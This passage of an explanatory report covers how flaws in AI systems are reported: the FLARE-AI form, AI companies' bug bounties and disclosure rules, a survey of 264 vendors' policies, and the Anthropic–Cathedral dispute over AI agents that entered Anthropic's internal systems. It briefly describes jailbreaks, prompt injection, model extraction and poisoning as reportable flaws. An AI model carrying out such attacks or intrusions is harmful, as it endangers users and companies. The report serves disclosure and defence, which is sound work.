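Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations between June and August 2025, including two from CERT/CC and nine from AI developers. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail. Developers explained that naming the model in a report is rarely enough, because the same model behaves differently on a website, through an API or inside another company's product. The DEF CON judges had run into this problem while processing reports, when they discovered that the event's setup made WildGuard more permissive than they had expected.

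After the consultation, contact details became optional on the form. "Policy violations" became "potential policy violations" because the original label could read as an admission that the reporter had done something wrong. The form now has separate questions about harm to individuals and harm to society, since a chatbot's flattery may look trivial in one conversation but serious across millions.

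### How FLARE-AI handles a report

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, FLARE-AI stops the normal process and directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing or submitting such material can be a crime.

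The form uses the other two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. The dangerous medical answer would be a real-world incident if somebody had followed it and been harmed, and a hazard otherwise. The reporter doesn't need to know these terms, and the form then shows her only the questions that apply to her case.

FLARE-AI requires six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Steps to reproduce the flaw and statistics on how often it occurs are optional. This is considerably less than the 2025 proposal called for. It probably makes sense for an ordinary user who has seen one alarming answer, but the recipient will have to do the testing that the DEF CON judges demanded from participants.

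The reporter can download the finished report and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list of developers, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI preselects likely recipients based on her answers. It writes the report in a format that other organizations' software can read, and is designed to convert it into the formats that CERT/CC and the CVE program use.

The paper's sample report concerns model extraction, in which an outsider recovers part of a company's private model by querying it. The reporter says he recovered the final layer of some OpenAI models through the company's public API. He rates the severity as high and the flaw as uncommon. He lists the violated policy as the "implicit expectation" that a model's internals stay private, which would fit CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability. He answers yes to the question about harm, but the only extraction he describes is his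 own test, so a recipient might prefer to call the flaw a vulnerability.

The reporter intends to disclose the flaw within 30 days, sooner than CERT/CC's usual 45, and lists OpenAI and a general AI flaw database as the recipients. If other companies' interfaces had the same weakness, those companies might not hear about it from either recipient. Under FLARE-AI's routing rules, a security vulnerability should also go to CERT/CC. If the reporter agreed to send it there, the report would enter VINCE, and CERT/CC could warn the other companies. McIlvenny says CERT/CC staff can also issue CVE IDs and vulnerability notes for such reports.

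FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it launched on 1 July 2026, and Zhu and colleagues said it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. Even when all the connections work, a safety flaw with no attacker will be harder to handle than the extraction report, because the routing rules send security vulnerabilities to CERT/CC but send incidents of actual harm to incident databases. The AI Incident Database has no process for coordinating a response among companies. FLARE-AI can send the medical answer to several developers at once, but it cannot negotiate a date with them or follow up with those that don't reply, as the 2025 paper proposed its Center would do.

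Federal efforts have not yet filled this gap. A House bill introduced in June 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a voluntary reporting program and a national database for AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. But a release from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, shows that the sponsors present the bill mainly as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models. The government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse deals with software flaws that AI discovers, according to Hale's (2026) *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

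### Open problems

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Security researchers used early versions to file real flaws they had already found, and their complaints about confusing terms and missing options led to improvements. Longpre and colleagues present the design as their main contribution and leave measuring reporting rates, triage and coordination to future work, which is reasonable for a new system. An easier form could also bring in many more weak reports. Some of the researchers they consulted warned that slight variations on one prompt could flood the system, and suggested software that recognizes near-duplicates.

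The broad definition of a flaw means that deciding what to report involves value judgments about how AI should behave, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that other people may dispute theirs. They respond that the code is open, so anyone who adopts the system can replace its categories. But if many organizations do this, their reports will again be hard to compare, which is one of the problems FLARE-AI is meant to solve. For triage, it may matter more that the form records what happened separately from the policy it supposedly violated, so two companies can agree that a model gave a certain answer even if they disagree about whether it should have.

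A collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers. Longpre and colleagues respond that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally and that reporters decide who receives them. This removes the most obvious target, but the design also lets recipients retrieve reports and export them in bulk, so the reports must presumably be stored somewhere. Sending a report to a dozen organizations also creates a dozen copies, any of which an attacker could steal. The design limits that risk by giving full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases.

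## AI companies' bug bounties and disclosure policies

FLARE-AI can deliver a report to an AI company, but the company then handles it under its own rules. Many AI companies run bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for reports of flaws. The company decides which flaws qualify, judges each report, sets the reward and often controls when the finder may publish. CERT/CC, which has no product to protect, can publish over a vendor's objection, as it did with Keras. A bounty also involves only one vendor, so nobody is responsible for telling a competitor whose model has the same flaw.

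Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, cite earlier research showing that bug bounties bring in more reports, often at lower cost than internal security work. They also cite studies in which finders complained about slow replies, disputes over severity and a lack of feedback.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for

OpenAI has separate bounties for security and safety. In March 2025 it raised the top reward in its security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000. The top figure rose again in November 2026, to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Schock (2026), in *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*, reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional finding up to $100,000. Bonuses for quality, loyalty and special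 campaigns make up the rest of the $172,000. The maximum reward for a single finding before bonuses therefore seems unchanged since March 2025.

The safety bounty pays much less, with a maximum of $7,500 according to the technology journalist Tom Quinn, for flaws such as an AI agent carrying out a harmful action at scale. Researchers have to apply. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat what a search engine would find. The company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. The chatbot's dangerous medical answer might meet the first condition, but the reporter would struggle to show a specific remedy.

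In 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a "universal" jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many dangerous questions. OpenAI chooses participants from applicants.

Anthropic limits its public bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code. In its May 2026 rules, it excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations and asks people to email those to a separate address. The bounty is open to anyone with a HackerOne account who is not under US sanctions or living in a sanctioned country. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw. It may pay $100 for a report that only leads it to describe a risk in its documentation.

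The same rules bar researchers from revealing a flaw to the public or any third party without Anthropic's written permission. They refer researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines but set no deadline for Anthropic to give that permission. Read literally, the ban covers CERT/CC, so researchers would need Anthropic's permission before asking a coordinator for help. Anthropic does promise never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws in other companies' services. It also reserves the right to share a report with third parties to get a flaw fixed, but it doesn't commit to warning other developers.

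Google, like the other two companies, treats misuse of a model separately from security. When Piao and colleagues collected its policies in 2025, Google accepted reports of model extraction, did not count jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, and sent reports of abuse to a dedicated Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program. It graded AI reports by the flaw's potential impact and how likely that impact was.

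A company can pay for a report without telling its users about the flaw. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub each paid for reports of flaws in their AI agents, but none of them assigned a CVE ID or published an advisory. Without either, people still running an old version may never learn that they are exposed. Anthropic did add to the security section of its documentation. GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue it could not reproduce, then paid $500.

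A flaw in a model's behavior is even less likely to get a CVE ID. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its policy on assigning CVE IDs and encourages people to report them through other channels.

### The policies of 264 AI vendors

These three companies are unusual in having detailed rules. Piao and colleagues took 264 AI vendors from product lists by the research firm Gartner, then searched the vendors' websites and the main bounty platforms for disclosure policies. They found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, or 36%. Another 40% paid for reports, 16% had a disclosure program without payment, and the remaining 8% offered only an email address or similar contact.

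Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI vulnerabilities or risks in their policies. Among companies that build foundation models, 48% mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms that had no channel. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% included a safe harbor, compared with 18% of the rest.

From the 48 policies, Piao and colleagues extracted 140 mentions of a specific kind of flaw and recorded whether the vendor put it in or out of scope:

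| Kind of flaw | In scope / mentions | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 / 9 | 100% |
| Authorization | 8 / 8 | 100% |
| Authentication | 2 / 2 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 / 10 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting the training data) | 6 / 7 | 86% |
| System integrity | 5 / 6 | 83% |
| Supply chain (flaws in outside components) | 4 / 5 | 80% |
| Inference attacks (deducing private data from a model's answers) | 4 / 5 | 80% |
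| Adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs) | 4 / 5 | 80% |
| Policy violations | 4 / 5 | 80% |
| Information disclosure | 7 / 9 | 78% |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in a model's input) | 10 / 14 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 / 6 | 67% |
| Resource consumption | 1 / 2 | 50% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 / 22 | 45% |
| Other | 3 / 7 | 43% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 / 11 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 / 7 | 14% |

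Many of these shares are based on only a few policies. If one more vendor accepted reports of hallucinations, that share would double. The shares also exclude the 216 vendors whose policies don't mention AI, so the 27% for jailbreaks represents three of 264 companies.

Vendors generally accept reports of flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as by letting one customer read another's data, whether the attacker used a database query or a prompt. They are much less willing to accept complaints about what a model says. Only 5% of the 264 vendors accept reports about discrimination, toxic content or misinformation, though such problems made up 41% of the roughly 320 recorded incidents involving vendors in the study. The incident records come largely from the press and the public, so they probably overstate the share of visible harms and miss security flaws that companies fixed quietly.

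Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 vendors (17%) they call "proactive" address AI reports and offer some way to submit them. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, give detailed guidance. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and the other eight, including OpenAI at the time, direct AI reports to an unpaid channel.

The largest group, 115 vendors (44%), is "silent". These companies accept vulnerability reports but have not updated their policies for AI. They may still act on reports of AI vulnerabilities. For example, Cursor's policy does not mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company has patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code.

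The other 103 vendors (39%) are "restrictive". The label is a little misleading, since only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports and the other 96 are the companies with no channel. A startup that has never written a policy may have no view on AI flaws.

### Whether jailbreaks belong in a bounty

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said such reports showed too little impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the results were hard to reproduce. Four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw. Google argued that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and that preventing them completely may be infeasible. OpenAI argued that model safety problems are not separate bugs it can fix directly.

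Google's point that the effects stay within the user's own session is persuasive when users trick a chatbot into insulting them, but not when the chatbot helps them make a weapon, because the victims would be other people. OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a biology jailbreak suggests that the company accepts this distinction.

The difficulty of fixing jailbreaks is a weak reason to refuse reports of them, but a better reason not to pay for every one. The judges at DEF CON stopped paying for easy jailbreaks within a day, and a company with hundreds of millions of users would receive many more. But a business that builds a product on the model would want to know about a reliable jailbreak even if the developer could not fix it, much as CERT/CC thought buyers should know about the weakness in gradient descent.

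Paying for jailbreaks may also help companies build better defenses, a view Piao and colleagues attribute to Anthropic, which had expanded its bounty to test its safeguards. They don't argue that companies should bring harmful outputs into scope, but they recommend that companies at least monitor safety problems through a dedicated channel and let outside researchers study the data. That seems a sensible minimum, though the company would still decide which trends matter.

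### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral disagreed publicly about whether Cathedral had followed the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program. Cathedral, whose founders came from the US government's former Department of Government Efficiency, reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other companies' business software. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), Cathedral called the result a "wake-up call" for every American company and said the agents took less than 12 hours to find a way to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

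Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and basic account records. It said they had earlier spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. It accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

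*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, adds detail to both accounts. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

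Anthropic's May 2026 rules allowed researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it existed. Researchers could not keep data or deliberately read communications, and they had to report any data they came across. If Cathedral's agents deliberately opened Slack messages, they seem to have broken these rules. But an agent may have to open something to prove that it can, and the public accounts don't show how much the agents opened or what Cathedral left out of its report.

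It is also unclear how far the bounty covered the software involved. Anthropic's separate disclosure program excluded systems under a third party's control, but it may not have applied to Cathedral. Under the bounty rules, flaws that a third party has to fix can earn a discretionary reward of $100.

The rules also still give Anthropic "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, which the 2024 safe-harbor proposal objected to. Anthropic may well be right about Cathedral's conduct, but it was judging a company that had just embarrassed it.

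A coordinator could have helped with the flaws, because many other companies use the same business software and needed to know whether they were exposed. It could also have published each side's position, as CERT/CC did in its Keras note, but it could not have decided whether Cathedral broke the bounty's rules.

On 2 November, a week after the dispute became public, OpenAI announced that Cathedral would help test its defenses. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's teams using OpenAI's models, which lets the two companies agree in advance on what the agents may open.

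### AI companies as finders of bugs

AI companies now also report large numbers of flaws in other people's software, which puts them in the finder's position. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time it gives vendors and the maintainers of open-source projects before it publishes. The changes apply to reports it makes from 1 January 2027:

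| Step | Old period | New period |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Referral to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

The period for flaws that attackers are already using stays at seven days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for 14 more days. Anthropic will negotiate a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in technical standards.

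Anthropic's main argument against long embargoes is that a bug one AI model can find is increasingly likely to be found by somebody running another model. If there is a 20% chance each month that another person finds the same flaw, the chance that somebody has found it rises to about 49% after three months, so a long embargo protects users less than it appears to. Anthropic also argues that AI helps maintainers write fixes faster.

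CERT/CC also cites rediscovery in defending its 45-day deadline, but doubts that a shorter one would make vendors work faster. If it is right, publishing an unpatched flaw after 30 days mainly tells more attackers about it. But publication at least lets users protect themselves if Anthropic is right that attackers will soon know about the flaw anyway. Whether the shorter deadline is better probably depends on the project, particularly on whether anyone is paid to maintain it.

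The figures suggest that many maintainers are struggling to keep up. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. That proportion should rise because patches take time, but some serious flaws have already outlasted the old 90-day limit. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is giving maintainers of the affected projects 30 more days before it publishes those flaws.

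The reports themselves create some of the burden. Outside security firms checked 1,862 of them before Anthropic sent them. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and it warns that these may include false positives. It also says in *About this dashboard* that it found many duplicates among its reported findings. It tries to help by including a patch where it can and by agreeing on a manageable pace before sending a project a large batch.

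Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI does not commit to a strict timeline for disclosing flaws and usually publishes them only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw or the vendor does not respond, and it may bring in national response teams. It generally won't take part in other companies' bug bounties. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a program with the security firm Trail of Bits in which engineers review AI findings and help maintainers write patches.

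OpenAI's October 2026 plan deals with critical flaws in software that many products share. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), the plan came out of a two-month response to flaws in PHP, the language behind many websites. The security firm Calif found one of these flaws with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, found it independently, which slightly supports Anthropic's argument about rediscovery.

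The plan has five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organizations that need time to prepare, such as software distributors and hosting providers, get early notice.
3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators once the fix and publication plan are settled.
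5. After the patch comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

Maintainers decide who learns of a vulnerability before it is made public, based on an organization's role in protecting others, the time it needs and whether it can keep the information confidential. This resembles how CERT/CC handles downstream vendors, with a larger role for governments and for AI in testing the patch. But OpenAI has not settled on a deadline, and has asked maintainers and researchers how long the embargo should last.

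### Deadlines for the companies' own models

Anthropic has not accepted a comparable deadline for itself. Its 30- and 45-day limits generally do not apply to reports that outsiders send to Anthropic, and its bounty rules require its written confirmation before publication but set no deadline for giving it. A researcher who finds a flaw in Anthropic's systems may therefore have to wait indefinitely to publish, even though a volunteer who maintains a free software library may have only 30 days to fix a serious flaw that Anthropic finds. This criticism applies less to OpenAI because it does not hold other vendors to a fixed deadline either.

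The difference is hard to justify for ordinary security flaws. Anthropic can update a service on its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything, and it has far more staff than most open-source projects. A deadline for flaws in a model's behavior is harder to design. Retraining takes time and may not remove the flaw, but CERT/CC's practice of negotiating longer periods for difficult fixes would allow for this. Publishing a working biology jailbreak could also help someone do great harm, so a company could agree to a date for telling the public that the flaw exists while keeping the prompts secret.
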